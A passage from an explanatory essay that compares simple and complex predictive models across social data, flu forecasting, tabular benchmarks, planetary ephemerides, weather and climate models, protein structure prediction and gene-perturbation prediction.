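Scoring only yes-or-no answers also favours simple models, as it did with the mangoes. A judge might well care whether a risk is 55% or 90%, and a model may need more detail than a list of three rules to estimate such probabilities accurately.

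### The Fragile Families Challenge

Gigerenzer also says that simple methods typically do as well as complex ones at making predictions about families at risk. The main evidence comes from a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. From the nearly 13,000 variables collected by the time the child was nine, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

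The organizers scored the entries on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen. Always predicting the average earned a score of about 0, and perfect predictions would have earned 1. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

The organizers' benchmark was a regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or a closely related measure, when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, even though entrants could use thousands more variables and any method they liked.

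The teams could train on only about half of the families, so they had roughly six times as many variables as training families. This makes the result hard to interpret, because the variables might contain a complex pattern that is impossible to find with about 2,000 examples.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They separated irreducible error from learning error, which comes from fitting a model to limited data. Some events that changed a child's life happened after the survey at age nine. The survey also missed other important facts or measured them badly. No model, however large, could have used this information. But they concluded that learning error also contributed, so a much bigger study might still give complex models an advantage.

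### Last week's flu figure against Google's model

Complex models can also fail because the world changes. In 2009 Google engineers published Google Flu Trends, a model that used internet searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were related to flu. They examined 50 million search queries and combined 45 variables based on them. The model had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer, so when swine flu struck in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. The engineers expanded it to about 160 variables. It then overestimated the share of visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half, and Google shut it down in 2015.

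*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compares Google's flu model with a rule that has no adjustable parameters. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits related to flu this week will equal last week's share, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule missed the true figure by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's model by 0.38. Gigerenzer gives the relative errors as 9% and 20%.

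This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy, because the researchers used the CDC's final, revised figures, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. When they repeated the test with the first published figures, the rule's average error rose to 0.27 points, against 0.42 for Google's model. A linear regression on the previous week's figure did slightly better than the rule, with an average error of 0.24.

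The two methods also used different data, searches for Google's model and the previous week's official count for the rule. The study therefore shows that last week's count is a very good predictor, but not that a simple model of the search data would have beaten a complex one. Other researchers have combined both kinds of data. A published reply, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability and defends a role for models based on large datasets. The rule adapted quickly because it used only the previous week's count, and a complex model could also give recent data more weight.

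The rule's advantage depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Gigerenzer cites a later test of a neural network, a random forest and two linear models. None of them beat the rule at one or two weeks, but at three or four weeks the neural network was the most accurate. A single recent number is less informative about the more distant future, so a complex model can add more.

### Where complex models win on tables

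Single cases can't show how widely Rudin's claim holds, so benchmarks that compare many methods on many tabular datasets are a better test. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

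Other benchmarks from the same year favour large pretrained models. TabPFN is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. On each dataset, they scored the methods from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. After tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.95 on classification, compared with 0.82 for CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program.

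A scale like this shows which method tends to win but not by how much. If every method on a dataset is between 72% and 73% accurate, the worst still scores 0 and the best 1. A method can therefore lead such a ranking consistently even if Rudin is right that the differences on noisy tables are usually too small to matter in practice.

*TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 51 datasets and also found that pretrained models did best on the smaller ones. Boosted trees remained strong overall, and other neural networks caught up when they were given more computing time and several were averaged. These results count against any general claim that complex models don't help on tabular data.

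Breiman's figures suggest that a forest improves on a single tree enough to matter when the inputs almost determine the answer. The forest made 73% fewer errors than a single tree on the letters data and 89% fewer on the shuttle data, but only 4% fewer on the diabetes data, where the inputs leave much more uncertain. The glass data are a partial exception, since the forest made 28% fewer errors but was still wrong 22% of the time. Some of these gains would probably be smaller if the forest were compared with an optimized tree.

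Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard methods on a new table and comparing their test errors before searching for a small model. If very different methods do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the slower search for an accurate small model is more likely to succeed.

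## Planets and weather: short laws and long computations

Small models can perform about as well as large ones on data about people, partly because the data are so noisy. Planetary motions contain very little noise, so astronomers can compare theories whose predictions differ by a tiny fraction of a degree. They can also count how many adjustable numbers each theory needs.

### From epicycles to relativity

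In the second century, Ptolemy described each planet's path with two circles. The planet moved around a small circle, called an epicycle, while the centre of that circle moved around a larger one surrounding the Earth. He needed two because he assumed the Earth was still, so one circle had to reproduce the Earth's motion around the Sun. If we measure directions from the Sun instead, one circle is enough. For most planets, Ptolemy also moved the large circle's centre to one side and let the epicycle's centre travel around it at varying speed.

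In 1609 Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses instead of circles. Isaac Newton showed in 1687 that elliptical orbits follow from a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also implies that the planets pull each other slightly off course. Albert Einstein's general relativity, published in 1915, corrects Newton's law very slightly.

The following table shows each theory applied to Mercury, which has the most elongated orbit of the eight planets. An arcsecond (″) is 1/3,600 of a degree.

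| Theory | Numbers that fix Mercury's direction from the Sun | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady motion on a circle around the Sun | 2 | up to 24° |
| Off-centre circle with varying speed (Ptolemy) | 4 | up to about 0.9° |
| Fixed ellipse (Kepler) | 4 | 575″ after a century |
| Ellipse disturbed by other planets (Newton) | 4, plus the other planets' masses and orbits | 43″ after a century |
| General relativity (Einstein) | the same as for Newton | under 0.1″ after a century |

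The last three errors are in the direction of the ellipse's long axis. Ptolemy's circle and Kepler's ellipse each use four numbers: the length of the planet's year, its position on a starting date, how far the orbit departs from a centred circle, and in which direction. The ellipse is more accurate because it has the right shape.

Astronomers could also have matched the ellipse by adding more circles. About seven circles of well-chosen sizes, each turning at a steady speed, would follow Mercury's ellipse to within a sixtieth of a degree. But enough circles can trace any closed path, even a square, so a theory that allows unlimited epicycles rules out almost nothing, whereas Kepler's theory allows only ellipses.

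Newton's theory needs more numbers than Kepler's to describe the planets' motion. A full orbit in three dimensions takes six numbers, so eight planets take 48. Kepler's laws add one constant, which links the size of each orbit to the length of the planet's year, for a total of 49. Newton's law instead adds the masses of the Sun and the eight planets, for a total of 57, but it also predicts how the planets disturb each other and covers moons, comets and falling objects.

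The long axis of Mercury's elliptical orbit turns by about 575″ per century relative to the stars. By Newton's law, Venus causes about 278″ of this, Jupiter 154″, the Earth 90″ and the other planets 10″. These add up to 532″ and leave 43″ unexplained.

Astronomers tried to explain the error in Mercury's orbit by adding unseen bodies and by changing the law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier had predicted Neptune's position in 1846 from disturbances in Uranus's orbit. In 1859 he proposed that unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit were disturbing Mercury, but nobody found them. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This extra constant removes Mercury's error, but it would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 138″ per century more than Newton's law does, and later work on the Moon ruled out that extra turning.

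In general relativity, the ellipse turns on each revolution by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035″. Mercury goes around the Sun 415 times in a century, so the total is 43″. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. His equations are much harder to solve than Hall's, but Hall's law could have fitted almost any leftover angle, and general relativity could fit only this one.

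### A short law and a long list of bodies

An ephemeris is a table of the predicted positions of planets and other bodies. To make one, astronomers start with a position and velocity for each body, calculate the forces, move the bodies forward by a short time step and repeat. They then adjust the starting values and masses until the results match observations as closely as possible.

Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021), in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, describe two ephemerides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. DE440 covers the years 1550 to 2650. It includes the Sun, the eight planets, Pluto, the Moon, 343 asteroids and 30 large bodies beyond Neptune, as well as a ring that stands for the smaller bodies there. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical integration and analysis of mars orbital dynamics*, calculated roughly how far each influence shifts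 Mars over 30 years:

| Influence | Shift in Mars's position |
|---|---|
| Planets, Pluto and the Moon | 1,000,000 km |
| General relativity (the Sun's main effect) | 100 km |
| 343 asteroids | 10 km |
| The Sun's slight flattening | 100 m |
| The Sun's rotation (a further effect of relativity) | 10 m |
| 30 large bodies beyond Neptune | 10 m |
| The ring of smaller bodies beyond Neptune | 10 m |

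How many of these a model needs depends on the accuracy required. The first row is enough for pointing a small telescope, but spacecraft engineers need more, because radio signals measure the distance to Mars to within about a metre. DE440 typically matches the measured distances to three Mars orbiters to within 0.7 metres, and recent laser measurements of the distance to the Moon to within 1.3 centimetres.

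Those figures are errors on the data used in the fit, and predictions of new distances are less accurate. *Boosting decision trees for Main Belt Asteroid selection in planetary ephemerides* (Mariani, Fienga and colleagues, 2025) identifies predicting future distances to Mars as the main weakness of current ephemerides. The asteroids' orbits are well known but most of their masses are not, so those masses have to be estimated in the fit.

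Mariani and colleagues tested whether the list of asteroids was too long. They ranked the 343 asteroids by how much changing each one's mass would affect the fit to tracking data from one Mars orbiter. Ceres, Pallas and Vesta accounted for more than 80% of the total importance. They then removed asteroids one at a time, starting with the least important, and refitted the whole ephemeris. With 147 removed, it fitted the data almost as well as before and predicted later measurements about as well or better. The estimates of the remaining masses also became about 15% more precise on average. We would expect this from the classical theory of overfitting, since each unnecessary mass absorbs some of the noise.

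That still leaves 196 asteroids, whose masses can't be derived from any law of gravity. A model that predicts Mars to the metre therefore has to contain many separate facts, which supports a modest form of the claim that accurate models must be complex. The list of facts is long compared with Newton's law but short compared with a neural network. Storing a mass, a position and a velocity for each of DE440's 384 individual bodies takes seven numbers per body, or 2,688 in total, which is about 21 kilobytes at ordinary computer precision.

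### A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A network can also learn to predict planets' next positions from their past positions alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to do this on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets.

The network predicted the planets' positions well, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it was. The predictions were still coarse compared with those in an ephemeris, a table of calculated planetary positions. The network predicted each coordinate as one of 7,000 intervals covering 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each interval was about 2.1 million kilometres wide.

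Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law. They trained it further on a few correct examples of the force on a planet, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. Next they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its force predictions implied. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass but not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

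The network may not have needed Newton's law to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pulls on each other, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough to predict its motion. Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses and again found a nonsensical force law, but two bodies that attract only each other also move on ellipses.

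In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer can learn either Kepler's theory or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it receives. They changed the training by giving the network exact coordinates instead of intervals, and by adding noise to the past positions so that it would learn to recover from its own small errors. They then looked for a linear map from the network's activations to the quantities in each theory.

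With 100 past positions, the activations encoded the shape and direction of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the results were reversed, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

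and the acceleration depends only on the distance and direction of the Sun.

The network with the longer input, which had learned Kepler's ellipses, predicted these orbits more accurately. An ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points averages out much of the noise, whereas the formula above doubles any error in the current position. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

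Together, these experiments show that a large model can predict data well without containing the short law that generates it.

### Forecasting weather from equations

The laws that govern the atmosphere are also short enough to fit on a page. Newton's laws of motion describe how the air moves, and a few more equations track heat, water and the total amount of air. The ideal gas law links pressure to temperature and density.

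Nobody can solve the equations exactly, so forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each one changes in steps of a few minutes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its boxes are about 9 kilometres wide and stacked in 137 layers, roughly 900 million in all. Most clouds and gusts are smaller than a box, so the model also uses approximate formulas for the average effect of clouds, turbulence, sunlight and the ground. Scientists have tuned the constants in these formulas over decades.

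The model also needs the current state of every box. Instruments measure only some of them, so forecasters fill in the rest by combining the observations with a recent forecast. The result, called an analysis, always contains errors.

Chaos makes these errors grow. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from numbers he had rounded to three decimal places, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. If errors double every two days, an error of 0.1°C grows to 3.2°C in ten days, and halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms double much faster and spread to larger features, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

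The planets are chaotic too, but their errors take about ten million years to grow tenfold, so an ephemeris can cover thousands of years.

Chaos also affects how complex the most accurate model has to be. The best forecast for a few days ahead depends on details from all over the world. The best forecast for a few months ahead is little more than the usual range of weather for the time of year, adjusted for slow influences such as ocean temperatures, and a small table could hold most of it. For times in between, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, to estimate how likely each outcome is.

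### Learned forecasters

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) replaces the equations with a neural network. It starts from the same analysis as the physical model, predicts the weather a few hours later, and uses each prediction as the input for the next. ECMWF trains the ensemble version on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, then on its own more recent analyses. Physical models helped to produce all of this training data.

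The learned ensemble has run alongside the physical one since July 2025, and each consists of about 50 forecasts. A physical forecast takes hours on a supercomputer. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the learned system needs a single graphics processor, takes less than a minute and uses a tiny fraction of the energy. The physical model is much slower even though it rests on a much shorter list of laws.

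The learned system is also more accurate on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% lower than the physical system's. Its rainfall forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time. Clare, Hahner and colleagues' *Implementation of AIFS v2* describes the second version, which also predicts ocean waves, with wave-height errors about 10% lower than the newest physical model's.

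The physical system still predicts some things better. The learned system predicts the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately but makes the storms too weak, so its errors in strength are generally larger. One likely reason is that its main training data divide the world into squares about 31 kilometres wide, which are too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds. ECMWF also found that the first learned ensemble was worse at predicting temperatures about 16 kilometres up.

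Learned systems can also lose accuracy when their inputs change. When ECMWF upgraded its physical model, the analyses changed substantially, and the first AIFS's errors in forecasting temperature near the ground grew by up to 20%. Clare and colleagues removed almost all of this loss by training the second version on some of the new analyses.

They also improved how the network represents rising and sinking air in the tropics, which had been physically wrong, but this did not directly improve its scores. Like the transformer trained on orbits, the network could predict well without getting the underlying physics right.

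Google's learned models have done especially well on hurricanes. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. In five-day forecasts, Google DeepMind's model missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, and the main American physical model by 360. The comparison left out ECMWF's physical model, which has long been the standard to beat. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center later found Google's model to be the season's best computer guidance for both the path and the strength of storms.

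Learned models therefore do not inevitably underestimate cyclone strength, and the design of their training may matter. If a storm is equally likely to go left or right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict a blurred, weaker storm in the middle. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model that instead learns to produce an ensemble of forecasts. Its training score rewards forecasts that are close to the actual weather and a spread that matches the real uncertainty. The model's forecasts for different places fit together realistically, although the training scored each place separately.

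By 2026, Google's model could forecast hurricanes three days ahead as well as earlier models could two days ahead, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In the same article, a Hurricane Center forecaster warns that an individual model's predicted path for a storm can change wildly from one run to the next. The Center therefore blends several models, both learned and physical.

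Google's newest general model, WeatherNext 3, has 2.4 times as many parameters as its predecessor. dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports that it outperformed the American and European physical systems in tests of temperature, wind speed and humidity, and that its rainfall forecasts were 60% better than the previous version's. The technical paper, *WeatherNext 3*, explains that earlier learned models used only analyses and inherited their errors, whereas the new one also takes in recent satellite data and learns from weather station measurements. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better data rather than the larger network.

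These results are strong evidence that large learned models are useful when computing is limited, but weaker evidence that an accurate forecaster has to be large in principle. With unlimited computing, a physical model could use much smaller grid boxes and far fewer approximations, and might then beat every learned model from the same starting data.

A forecaster can trace a physical model's prediction back to causes such as warm water or a change in the wind, even though nobody can follow its 900 million boxes in their head. Tracing a prediction through a learned network's parameters is much harder. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," the meteorologist Michael Lowry says of the learned models in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

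### A linear model of the climate

Climate scientists study the same atmosphere as weather forecasters, but they predict the average weather decades from now for a given path of emissions. Individual storms mostly cancel out in such averages, much as the motions of individual molecules do in the pressure of a gas, so a much simpler model might be enough.

Full climate models simulate the atmosphere and oceans for centuries. One set of runs can take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so researchers also build emulators, which are fast models that imitate the slow ones. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, compared neural-network emulators with linear pattern scaling, a method from around 1990. It has two steps:

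global temperature = w × total CO₂ emitted so far + b

local value = wᵢⱼ × global temperature + bᵢⱼ

Each square on the map has its own wᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, so the method needs 27,648 parameters on a grid of 96 by 144 squares. The leading neural network, ClimaX, has 108 million.

The researchers used a standard benchmark called ClimateBench. Emulators learn from a climate model's results for several emissions scenarios, then predict the years 2080 to 2100 in a scenario they have not seen. These are the errors in the predicted maps, on the benchmark's own scale:

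| Target | Linear method | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rain and snow | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rain and snow | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 |

The linear method did better on three of the four targets. It did worse on the day–night difference, which depends strongly on airborne particles that the method leaves out. Across all twelve of the benchmark's scores, which include errors in global averages, each method was better on six.

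The result for temperature was unsurprising, because warming is nearly proportional to the total CO₂ emitted. Rainfall has a less simple relationship to emissions, and Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting. Even with fixed emissions, a simulated climate drifts up and down over decades because of chaos. ClimateBench averages only three runs for each scenario, which leaves much of this drift in the data, and a flexible network can fit it as if it were an effect of emissions.

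To test this, they used another climate model with 50 runs per scenario. They trained the linear method and a smaller network, with 485,000 parameters, on averages of different numbers of runs, then tested both against the average of all 50. For rain and snow, the linear method was better when trained on the average of three runs, the two were about equal at six, and the network was better after that. With all 50 runs, the network's error was 0.0748 millimetres per day, compared with 0.0785 for the linear method. For temperature, the linear method was better however many runs they used, with a final error of 0.099°C, compared with 0.135°C for the network.

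The rainfall result follows the classical pattern, in which a flexible model needs enough clean data before its flexibility helps. It also means the linear method's win on the original benchmark didn't show that the link between emissions and rainfall is simple.

The benchmark may also favour the linear method because the test scenario's emissions fall between those of the training scenarios. Lütjens and colleagues note that linear pattern scaling is known to break down when temperatures overshoot a target and then fall, since a region's climate may not return along the same path.

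## Proteins and cells: one success for large models and one for simple baselines

The linear climate emulator did about as well as a network with nearly 4,000 times as many parameters. Simple methods have also been hard to beat at predicting how cells respond when biologists switch genes on or off. By contrast, predicting protein shapes is one of the clearest successes for large models.

### Why known physics was not enough

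A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Twenty kinds of amino acid are common, and their order in the chain largely determines the shape. Predicting the shape from the order was an open problem for more than 50 years.

The laws that govern atoms are short, so in principle a computer could find a protein's shape by simulating how it folds. But each step of the simulation can cover only about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps. At each step, the computer calculates the forces among thousands of atoms in the protein and the surrounding water. The usual formulas for those forces are approximate, and a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, so small errors can favour the wrong shape.

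By around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun using statistics about evolution. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve, even if they are far apart in the chain. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one. A mutation that reverses one charge makes the two repel each other, unless another mutation reverses the other charge. Comparing versions of a protein from many species therefore gives clues about which amino acids touch.

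### What AlphaFold 2 computes

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the network that made this approach accurate. AlphaFold 2 takes in the protein's sequence and an alignment, a list of related sequences matched up position by position. It can also use the known shapes of a few related proteins.

The network works with two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and holds information about how they lie relative to each other. A stack of 48 blocks repeatedly updates the tables, passing information between them. Some updates involve three positions at once, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström, or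 Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

A final module computes a shape from the tables. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and then moves and rotates them over several rounds. The whole network then runs three more times, each time using its previous output as an extra input.

AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million parameters, but it also relies on external databases that it searches for related sequences, one of which covers 2.2 billion proteins. AlphaFold 2 is substantially less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 improves accuracy only a little.

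CASP, a contest held every two years, tests predictions of protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the contest's summed scores as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

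As with the weather, a physical simulation with unlimited computing time might do just as well, so this success doesn't show that an accurate predictor has to be large.

### Simpler designs and newer systems

AlphaFold 2 has many specialised parts, and later researchers have asked which of them are necessary. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, dropped the alignment, the table of pairs and the three-way updates. Their network consists of standard transformer blocks, much like those in image generators, and gradually turns random atom positions into a protein. These are its average scores on two sets of test proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

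| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold keeps most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy on easier proteins but loses much more on harder ones. Its advantages are that it runs on a laptop and can generate a range of shapes for a protein that moves. Without extra training, its estimates of how much different proteins move had a correlation of 0.44 with those from detailed simulations, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2.

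SimpleFold is simple in that it has few kinds of parts, but it is large. Even the smallest version relies on a separate language model with 3 billion parameters, which was trained on protein sequences and replaces the alignment. ESMFold uses a language model in the same way. Together, the largest version of SimpleFold and its language model have more than 60 times as many parameters as AlphaFold 2.

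The largest SimpleFold also learned from about 160,000 protein shapes found by experiment and nearly nine million predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. Its results therefore show that a network can do fairly well without AlphaFold 2's special parts once such predictions exist, but not that researchers could have reached that accuracy if those parts had never been used.

Newer systems also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules. Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and leads standard benchmarks for predicting how proteins bind to each other and how antibodies bind to their targets. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has a system called IsoDDE. It is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, AlphaFold 2's successor, on complexes of proteins and small molecules that differ greatly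 from IsoDDE's training data, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*.

### Adding up the effects of two genes

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. It copies active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows how active that gene is. Biologists can use CRISPR tools to make a chosen gene more or less active, then measure the RNA in thousands of individual cells. A model that predicted the results would make many of these experiments unnecessary.

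Several teams built neural networks for this task. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that its model beat another neural network, a prediction of no change, and a linear method based on an inferred gene network. Other teams trained foundation models, which first learn general patterns from the RNA of millions of untreated cells.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven of these models. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), and the other two were GEARS and CPA. The researchers asked the models' builders to check their code.

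One test used an experiment that had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The main baseline was an additive rule with nothing to fit:

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells

The activities are recorded as logarithms, so if A alone doubles a third gene's activity and B alone triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule over five random splits of the pairs.

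Like an ephemeris, the predictor combines a short rule with a long table of facts. The table contains the measured effects of each gene on its own. With 19,264 activities for each of the 100 genes and for the untreated cells, it holds nearly two million numbers.

By definition, the additive rule can't predict an interaction, where two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the seven models detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The baseline can detect some because it differs most from the additive rule where the rule predicts a large effect, and the true effect is sometimes much smaller than the sum.

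The researchers also tested predictions for single genes that the models had never seen switched, using three other datasets. Here the additive rule is no help, so they used a linear model instead. It describes each measured gene i by a list of ten numbers, gᵢ, and each switched gene j by another list of ten, pⱼ. A 10-by-10 table of weights W connects them:

activity of gene i after switching gene j = average activity of gene i + gᵢ W pⱼ

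None of the deep models they could test here consistently beat this model, or even the average alone. The consistent winner was the same linear model with its lists for the switched genes learned from similar experiments in another cell line. Lists that foundation models had learned from untreated cells helped much less.

### Replies and newer results

Some model builders blame the measures of accuracy. If switching off almost any gene stresses the cells in the same way, a model that always predicts this common response will score well when changes are measured relative to untreated cells, even though it reveals nothing about any particular gene. *Systema* found on ten datasets that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. It proposed measuring changes relative to the average response instead of untreated cells.

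Miller and colleagues go further in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, arguing that the negative results come largely from the measures used, and that deep models beat uninformative baselines on measures that reliably separate good predictions from uninformative ones. But an uninformative baseline is easier to beat than the additive rule, which uses the measured effects of both genes.

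The choice of measure can change which method scores better. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes a model that, in a test on simulated cells, scored 0.962 out of 1 for matching its predictions to the right perturbation but had a larger overall error than predicting the average response. A biologist who wants to know which genes have distinctive effects might prefer this model, while one who needs accurate activity levels should prefer the average. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use.

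*Where Simple Baselines Fail* calls the debate badly posed because the usual benchmarks mix easy cases with hard ones. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations. In others, they left repeatable effects unexplained, so a better model could improve on them.

In a harder contest in 2026, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, asked teams to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three unfamiliar cell lines, and gave them data only on untreated cells from those lines. The Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top teams started from measured effects in other kinds of cells, then adjusted them. Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with 0.4399 points, using its own data from more than 200 cell lines. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, using public data and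 no pretrained foundation model. Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263, combining measured effects with the output of X-Cell, a model with 4.9 billion parameters.

The leading models were poor at predicting how cell lines differ. The teams' predictions of one gene's effect in several lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real effects had a similarity of 0.55. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said current models add little to a measurement taken directly from another cell line.

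Google DeepMind's *CellGemma*, a late-2026 announcement, describes a language model trained on more than 564 million cell states. The model predicts only which genes will rise or fall relative to the average response, so it doesn't use capacity on the thousands that stay the same. In the company's study, it was the only model to beat the average on all 32 evaluations, and it captured nearly 50% more of the real signal. This shows that a large model can learn more than the common response. The announcement doesn't compare it with the additive rule or with a linear model trained on similar experiments.

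### Why the two problems turned out differently

The quality of the tests explains part of the difference. CASP compares predictions with unpublished atomic positions, and AlphaFold 2 scored far ahead of its competitors on several measures. Tests for cell models have been much easier to pass without useful predictions. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that all the models it tested matched overall gene activity well but predicted changes in it much less well. In Arc's 2025 contest, some entrants discovered that simple transformations of the data could multiply their scores. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models. Poor measures can therefore hide or exaggerate a model's ability, but they can't be the whole explanation, because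 the leading models in 2026 still failed to capture differences between cell lines.

Another possibility is that the effects of genes mostly just add up. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests this after finding that the additive rule is still competitive on pairs of genes. If so, the rule may be nearly as accurate for those pairs as any model could be, however large. The low rate of interactions supports this, but only for the pairs in one experiment on one cell line.

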